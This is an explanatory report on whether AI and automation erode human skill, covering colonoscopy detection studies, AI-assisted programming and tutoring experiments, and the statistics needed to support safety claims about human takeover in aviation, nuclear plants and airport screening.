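None of the simulator studies of airline pilots measured the pilots' skills before they began using automation. Hospitals can more easily compare doctors' skills before and after AI, because many adopted it only recently and already record how well their doctors work. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can now analyse the video during the examination and mark suspected growths on the screen.

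### Before and after AI at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off at random by date, so the researchers could see how doctors worked without it once they were used to having it on other days. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived.

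Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

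Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who regularly use AI come to rely on it and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help. Both suggest a loss of vigilance. Forgetting is less likely, because the doctors Budzyń and colleagues studied had decades of experience and still did nearly half their examinations without AI.

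The study found no such fall in detection of the most dangerous growths. Doctors found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These findings are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change.

### Other explanations for the fall

The trial began choosing days at random only after the AI was introduced, so patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers could adjust for both differences, but not fully for why patients needed the examination, because the reason was unknown in more than a third of cases.

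A change in the centres' work is harder to rule out. They did 795 of these colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been seeing different patients, though they were not necessarily busier overall. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking at the bowel wall, so they could not check whether examinations had become more rushed.

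The results on AI days add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the AI on, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had AI at all, though this difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped and only unaided detection had suffered, the rate on AI days should have risen above the old rate. Something else, such as the change in patients, may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, or the doctors may have become less attentive on all days and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues also concluded from the same numbers that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

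Detection fell at all four centres, which makes a purely local cause less likely. It fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates. The researchers acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They defended the short study period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons.

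Three letters to the journal responded to the findings. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors with AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They argued that this shift is harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to the letters, calling their own work "hypothesis-generating" and agreeing that less experienced doctors, whom they had not studied, needed separate trials.

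### Results from Norway and Japan

For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This measure is quicker than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory analysis.

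The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent but narrowly excludes a relative fall as large as the Polish one. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Most of that rise disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, because three doctors with lower rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

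Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm might therefore be temporary, which would fit a lapse in vigilance better than a lost skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since their detection rate did not improve even while it was on.

A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors went on using AI in some examinations and not others. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. They found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates even improved. But doctors may have improved over three years for other reasons,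 which could hide a harmful effect of AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was experienced.

The Japanese groups may have been less alike than they looked. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. Another possible explanation is that more patients with cancer went to the rooms without AI, even though the researchers tried to match the groups.

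| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On set days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | After the AI was removed | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Beginners excluded | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

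Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists. They do not establish whether doctors who use AI on some days pay less attention on the days without it.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish endoscopists had the skill before they started using AI. People who use AI from the start may never acquire it, a problem that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes from deskilling. Anyone who never learned the skill needs the original training, while a refresher may be enough for those who have lost it.

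*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which looked at accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on programmers, which studied skill acquisition. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, completed exercises with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone could search the web and read instructions. All then took a quiz. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish the exercises significantly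 faster. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails.

The engineers took the quiz straight after the exercises, when the AI group had hardly had time to forget anything, so that group had learned less. This limits what the experiment can show about experienced programmers. InfoQ (2026) quotes one critic's objection that the experiment measured how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general.

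How people use the assistant may affect how much they learn. Four engineers who left most of the work to the AI averaged below 40 per cent on the quiz, while five who asked it for explanations averaged above 65 per cent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cautions that these groups are too small to provide strong evidence. The engineers also chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

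*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) separates learning from forgetting more directly, because students took a quiz on what they remembered both immediately after a coding task and 48 hours later. Students with AI did better on the task, scoring 89 per cent against 69 for those without it. They did worse on both quizzes, scoring 41 per cent against 53 on the first and 39 against 52 on the second. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so nearly all of the gap arose while they were learning.

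A larger trial in school mathematics, by Bastani and colleagues, had a similar result. Among about a thousand pupils, access to an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

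In endoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, an AI that points at a growth could plausibly teach a trainee what to look for, while an AI that writes the code could leave a programmer with little to work out.

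### Working unaided and taking over

Researchers can study unaided skill more easily in colonoscopy than in aviation. Doctors do many examinations, hospitals already record each result, and AI was adopted recently enough to compare the same doctors before and after. An airline would struggle to collect data on hundreds of comparable unexpected takeovers. Programming contests that ban AI also provide a routine measure of unaided skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses such contests to study competitive programmers, but its evidence is observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the changes in how they practise.

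However, working without AI is different from taking over when it fails. An endoscopist on a day without AI knows from the start that nothing will mark the growths, and can slow down to look again. A programmer who gets stuck can stop and read the instructions. The crew of flight 447 had neither advance warning nor time to stop and check. Detection rates on AI-free days therefore measure how well doctors work without AI, but not whether they notice when it misses something or can take over quickly.

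Debugging AI-written code is closer to taking over from automation, because the programmer has to recognise that the code is wrong and then repair it. In an experiment by Sankaranarayanan, reported in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), people built software with AI and later had to maintain it without AI. Of those who had used AI without restriction, 77 per cent failed, compared with 39 per cent of those whose AI use had been structured to support learning. The two groups had been equally productive while building, so the difference was not visible in their output. However, participants knew that they no longer had the AI.

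### AI-free days and other countermeasures

Some doctors doubt that every old skill is worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. This argument is fair where a better tool can handle the old tool's failures, but weaker where the person is the only backup.

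For skills that clinicians need to keep, van de Sande and colleagues proposed scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation. They also proposed that hospitals audit results with AI separately from results without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov proposed similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial of the idea. Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

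The Polish centres had, in effect, already tried AI-free days. The AI was off for 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47 per cent), and detection without it still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it, though it may have reduced it. The Japanese doctors also worked regularly without AI and showed no decline. Unlike the hand-back experiments, neither study had a comparison group that always used automation, so neither can show what effect the unaided work had.

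An AI-free day also gives a doctor little feedback, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. A hospital could provide this feedback by running the AI out of the doctor's sight and showing the doctor afterwards what it would have marked.

Another proposal is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which covers any measure that makes people think before they accept advice. Budzyń and colleagues suggested future research on cognitive forcing, but did not propose a particular method or cite a trial of whether it preserves unaided skill. Judging first would suit a doctor reading a stored X-ray or a programmer reviewing code, but it is harder in a live colonoscopy, where the AI marks a growth as soon as the camera passes it.

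Experiments have tested other ways of keeping people thinking, mostly with learners. In the mathematics trial, a tutor with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided the harm to exam scores. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which contrastive explanations, which set the AI's choice against an alternative, improved people's immediate unaided performance more than one-sided explanations did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested whether raising the cost of AI help would discourage people from relying on it. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available at a high or low cost, then alone again. Their scoring rate rose by 1.32 with low-cost AI, 1.66 with high-cost AI and 1.95 with no AI. The pattern is consistent with easy help getting in the way of learning, but the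 difference between low-cost AI and no AI could well be due to chance.

Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, argued against withholding AI from trainees and proposed instead that they practise in simulations where the AI and the human disagree. They did not test this, but such practice is closer to a takeover than an AI-free day is, because the trainee has to decide whether the AI is wrong.

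The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after a hospital introduces AI. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), adds that hospitals may consider withdrawing the AI if it has unwanted effects, and may need a period without it to measure doctors' own ability. These are expert opinions, and the statement reports that no study had tested training in how to work with AI.

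A hospital that can switch its AI on and off by date could run the missing trial at little extra cost by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI one day a week, others one day a month, and the rest not at all until a short test at the end, which every doctor would take without AI. Comparing the groups' detection rates in that test would show whether AI-free days help and how many are enough. To test something closer to a takeover, the hospital could add recorded examinations in which the AI fails to mark a growth, and count how many doctors notice it.

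## What a safety claim about human takeover would need

Trials of AI-free days could show whether regular unaided work maintains people's skills. A safety claim also needs the rate at which takeovers fail, and the simulator tests of airline pilots are far too small to provide it. Aircraft regulators leave this rate out of their calculations, and nuclear regulators estimate it partly from expert judgement. Airport security comes closest to measuring a similar rate in everyday work.

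### The formula

If every failed takeover leads to the hazard, then

hazard rate = rate of demands × probability that a takeover fails.

Suppose a system needs a human takeover once every 100,000 hours, and its designers claim that the hazard occurs no more than once in 10 million hours. The system will need about 100 takeovers in 10 million hours, so the claim holds only if at most one takeover in 100 fails.

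More reliable automation relaxes this limit. With one demand per million hours, one takeover in ten could fail and the claim would still hold. But operators would get less practice, as Bainbridge pointed out, so a larger share of their takeovers might fail.

### How many successful trials it takes

The obvious way to support a figure of 1 in 100 is to put operators through many takeovers and count the failures. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If each takeover has a probability *p* of failing and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

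upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true probability were any higher, a perfect record of that length would occur less than one time in 20. When the number of trials *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the probability of failure | Demands per 10 million hours at which the claim would hold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | About 6 |
| 126 | 2.3% | About 43 |
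| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, and the largest of the other simulator tests had 126. Both tests were too small to have supported the example claim, even if every pilot had performed perfectly.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 per cent bound from 299 to 473, and two failures raise it to 628. Even operators whose true failure rate is 1 in 200, half the rate the claim allows, have a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. An employer should therefore plan for more trials than the minimum and decide on the number beforehand, because testing until the results look good enough will overstate how safe the operators are.

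Testing the same people repeatedly is easier than finding 299 different people, but it provides less evidence, because someone who handles a fault well once will probably handle it well again. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* describes how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same). If 30 pilots each complete ten trials without a failure and *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 107 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to 2.8 per cent. If *ρ* is 1, they count as 30, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. A test without failures gives no way to estimate *ρ*, so the analyst has to assume a value.

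Announced tests cause a different problem, which more trials cannot fix. Pilots do better when they expect a failure, so a thousand announced trials would only measure the wrong probability more precisely. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, points out in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) that testers may never see a rare error by chance, but that to provoke it they may have to prime the pilot in a way that changes the result. A pilot who has just had one unannounced failure will also expect another, so the cleanest design would give each of several hundred pilots a single surprise.

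Those pilots also have to be representative. Suppose that nine pilots in ten would fail one takeover in 1,000, and the rest would fail one in ten. The overall failure rate is then just above 1 in 100, and the weakest tenth account for more than 90 per cent of the failures. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but a sample of volunteers may contain few of the weakest pilots. Manufacturers face the same difficulty when they choose pilots to try out a new cockpit. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) discusses who can represent an ordinary qualified crew in such tests, which often use professional test pilots.

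### Late in the practice interval

An airline that tests pilots at the end of a training day measures them at their best, but they may have to take over eleven months later. In the earlier calculation of practice intervals, the failure rate rose from 1 to 17 in 1,000 over a year, passing the limit of 1 in 100 after about nine and a half months.

Whether this invalidates the safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. If demands are equally likely throughout the year, the average failure rate is about 6 in 1,000, so the fleet as a whole would meet the target, but flights whose crews were due for training would not. Passengers cannot choose a recently trained crew, so a claim that covers every flight has to use the failure rate at the end of the interval. The employer should therefore test people just before their refresher session and count only the first attempt.

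The kind of failure matters at least as much. Suppose that nine demands in ten are simple autopilot disconnections, where one takeover in 1,000 fails, and the tenth involves misleading instruments, where one in five fails. The overall failure rate is about 2 in 100, or twice the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the misleading instruments. Three hundred successful trials of the simple case would not reveal this. The tests have to include failures operators have not rehearsed, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The proportion of unforeseen failures is unknown, so the analyst needs to leave a margin for them.

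A designer who knows only the average improvement can't work out the missing probability, because it also depends on the failure rate before the improvement. Johnson found a benefit of 0.30 standard deviations for adaptive automation. If scores follow a bell curve and the failure rate starts at 2 per cent, an improvement of that size would lower it to 0.9 per cent, just inside the limit. If the rate starts at 20 per cent, the same improvement would lower it to about 13 per cent.

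### The cost of practice in service

Hand flying with passengers on board gives the pilot extra opportunities to make a mistake. It lowers the total risk only if

*d*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *m* × *e*.

On the left, *d* is the rate of demands, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities that a takeover fails without and with the practice. On the right, *m* is the number of practice occasions per hour of operation, and *e* is the extra probability of a hazard on each occasion.

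In a hypothetical example, there is one demand per 100,000 hours, and practice reduces the failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent. Over 10 million hours, practice therefore prevents four hazards. To get this practice, pilots fly one extra approach by hand for every 50 flight hours, or 200,000 approaches in total.

| Extra chance of a hazard per practice approach | Hazards added in 10 million hours | Hazards prevented | Net effect |
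|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 fewer |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 4 | 16 more |

If the automation failed a tenth as often, the same practice would prevent only 0.4 hazards, and each approach would have to be ten times safer for the practice to prevent as many hazards as it caused. This strengthens the case for practising in the simulator first. It also means an airline might reasonably encourage hand flying on an older aircraft and restrict it on a newer one.

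The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, describes a similar trade-off. Frequent checks find hidden faults sooner, but if they require complicated work on the flight line, mechanics may introduce new faults. The FAA therefore accepts that a less frequent check in a workshop can be safer.

Nobody appears to have measured both sides of the inequality for hand flying, the benefit of practice and the risk it adds. The benefit would be hard to measure directly, because an airline would need about 280 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent. The risk may be easier to study, because flight recorders already capture every approach. But an airline would need about 150,000 practice approaches without a hazard to show that the chance of one was below 1 in 50,000 per approach.

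### What aircraft certification assumes about the crew

Aircraft designers routinely multiply probabilities in this way for equipment. Their strictest limit, one catastrophe per billion flight hours from any one failure condition, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and attributed roughly a tenth of it to the design of aircraft systems. That gave one per 10 million hours for all systems. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

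Some catastrophes require two failures, one of which may have been hidden for some time. In the FAA's simplest example, the hidden fault is present one-thousandth of the time and the second failure happens once in a million hours, so the two coincide once in a billion hours. The takeover formula has the same form, with a person who cannot take over in place of the hidden fault. A skill that has faded unnoticed is much like a hidden fault, and refresher training serves the same purpose as a periodic check.

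The FAA does not require numbers for crew errors because it does not currently consider it feasible to produce them. Manufacturers must instead verify that the aircraft gives the necessary warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. Specialists and pilots review these points, sometimes with simulator or flight tests. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will do what is needed. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

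In the takeover formula, this amounts to setting the probability of failure to zero. The FAA's criteria for crediting crew action include the information pilots receive, the complexity of the action, the time it takes and whether it demands exceptional skill or strength. They don't include how recently the crew has practised, so recurrent practice doesn't affect the credit a manufacturer gets.

The FAA's method at least forces a redesign when reviewers think the crew won't cope, whereas an invented probability could make a poor design look acceptable. The FAA also points to the good safety record of aircraft certified using both numbers and judgement. But the method works only if the reviewers are right about the crew.

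The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. This assumption was wrong, but Boeing relied on it to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how rare a fault has to be, so the assumption also relaxed the requirements for the equipment.

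Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the tail surface that pushes the nose down. In service, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

The NTSB's account describes three crews who faced this. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and flew on to their destination. On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the correct switches, but the aeroplane was still badly out of trim. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

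If the true chance of failure had been 1 in 100, the probability of at least two failures in three demands would have been about 3 in 10,000. Two-thirds is not a reliable failure rate, because other crews may have dealt with the fault without attracting attention. But even if there were 27 unreported successes, a 1 in 100 chance of failure would have produced at least two failures only about 4 per cent of the time.

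The MAX also shows why a designer cannot estimate the two parts of the takeover formula separately and then multiply them. The fault that created the demand for a takeover also set off confusing alerts that made the takeover harder. The designer therefore has to estimate the probability of a failed takeover for that particular fault, including its other effects in the cockpit.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools to validate assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. GAMA's 2024 method is one response from industry. Specialists list the errors a crew might make, judge how serious each would be, and judge it again after allowing for warnings and other safeguards. The method could have drawn attention to the multiple alerts on the MAX. But it is qualitative and assumes a qualified crew, so it does not estimate how often takeovers fail or how the failure rate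 changes between practice sessions.

### How nuclear analysts put a number on human error

The nuclear industry uses a family of methods called human reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to fail at a particular task, so that engineers can combine the result with equipment failure rates. In the NRC's current method, IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst first describes the action precisely, including the signal that should prompt it and the time available. The analyst then divides the action into critical tasks and considers how each could go wrong. Operators may fail to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with another team.

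Each type of failure has a basic probability, which the analyst adjusts for conditions that make the task harder. If a team lacks drills or experience together, the weight is 2, which doubles the probability. A sudden rise in workload after a long quiet period has a weight of only 1.2 for most types of failure, even though it often accompanies a takeover from automation. Diagnosing a problem while doing another demanding task can carry a weight of 30.

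The analyst combines the resulting probability, *P*c, with the probability that the operators run out of time, *P*t:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t).

The NRC gives an example of the second part. Half of crews would finish an action within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24. The time available is also uncertain, with a median of 30 minutes. If both times are modelled with the same common shape of curve, the crew runs out of time in about 3 cases in 1,000. With a different curve for the time available, fitted to the same estimates, this rises to 25 in 1,000. If the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes, it falls to about 1 in 8,000. Whether the example claim of 1 in 100 is met would therefore depend on the choice of curve, even before the analyst considered operator mistakes.

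This method gives credit for recurrent practice, which aircraft certification does not. Training frequency is one of its weighted conditions and is rated as frequent, infrequent or highly infrequent. At plants that plan their training systematically, the analyst can base the rating on the task's place in the training programme, and a task outside the programme counts as highly infrequent. Recent training can also affect the estimate of how long a crew needs. But the frequency categories are too broad to distinguish an operator who practised yesterday from one whose next session is tomorrow.

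The NRC also wants the main estimate to represent average training and experience, because any of the operators might be on duty. Analysts include differences between operators in the uncertainty around the estimate, then check how extreme values would change the result. This is reasonable for estimating a plant's average risk over many years. But a claim that must hold for the least practised operator at the end of the interval should be based on the extreme value.

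Analysts cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two people who check each other. If each misses one fault in ten, both will miss one in 100 only if their errors are independent, and the same misleading display may deceive both. The NRC has developed a model of this dependence, which describes how one failure changes the conditions for the next action.

The method's numbers vary in quality. The NRC bases some on many sources of data on human error, including operators' simulator training, where people usually expect something to go wrong. For others it relies on experts. Three experts estimated the weights for poorly prioritised and scheduled work, which multiply the probability of misunderstanding a problem by 50. The NRC tells analysts who use these weights to document the uncertainty. Reactor operators' annual operating tests could provide better evidence if plants included unannounced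 faults and pooled the results of first attempts.

Human reliability analysis works well for comparing designs or finding the weakest step in a takeover. But a failure rate of 1 in 100 estimated by this method is much weaker evidence than 299 realistic trials without a failure.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports can test security screeners thousands of times during ordinary work. Screeners check X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. With threat image projection, a computer occasionally inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener sees the weapon and presses a button, the computer immediately reveals that it was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The computer records whether the screener caught or missed the weapon.

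Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who was writing in 1964 about people who monitored radar. Like airport screeners, they watched for rare events.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of the method. They analysed 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The computer was set to insert a threat into 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers first examined how many threats a screener must see before the score reliably separates good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability on a scale from 0, where chance explains all the differences between scores, to 1, where it explains none.

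About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images in the first six months of the study and 728 in the last six, more than any screener saw in that period. The number rose because screeners were catching more of the images, which made their scores harder to tell apart. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling plenty of data and using a large, representative library of images.

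A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also did better in these tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the projection score was associated with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item.

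Overall, screeners found the item in 79 per cent of covert tests. They did better on the fictional threats, so an airport that used the projection score to estimate its failure rate would overestimate its security. The score can still show which screeners need help and whether performance is changing. Covert tests give a more realistic failure rate, but only for the mixture of items and hiding places that the testers choose.

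The projected images may be too easy. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before, which could explain some of the improvement over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not separate this from a real gain in skill, and they had data from only one airport. They also could not measure false alarms, so a screener who stopped too many bags could have had an excellent score.

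People are more likely to miss a target when targets are very rare, so projecting a fictional weapon into about one in every 35 bags may improve screeners' vigilance as well as measure it. That benefit would last only while the images continued, and if an airport switched them off, the old scores might no longer apply. Steady testing can also reveal lapses within a shift. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study of such data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

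A similar system could measure whether plant operators notice faults that the automation misses. A computer could show a false reading on one display and remove it when the operator responded or after a few seconds, without affecting the real controls. Each operator would then face hundreds of unannounced tests a year. These tests would measure only whether operators notice faults. A screener who spots a weapon can hand the bag to a colleague to search, but an operator who notices a fault still has to diagnose it and take control, and those steps would need separate tests in a simulator. Most airliner failures would also need to be tested in a simulator, because a false airspeed reading in flight could cause an accident.
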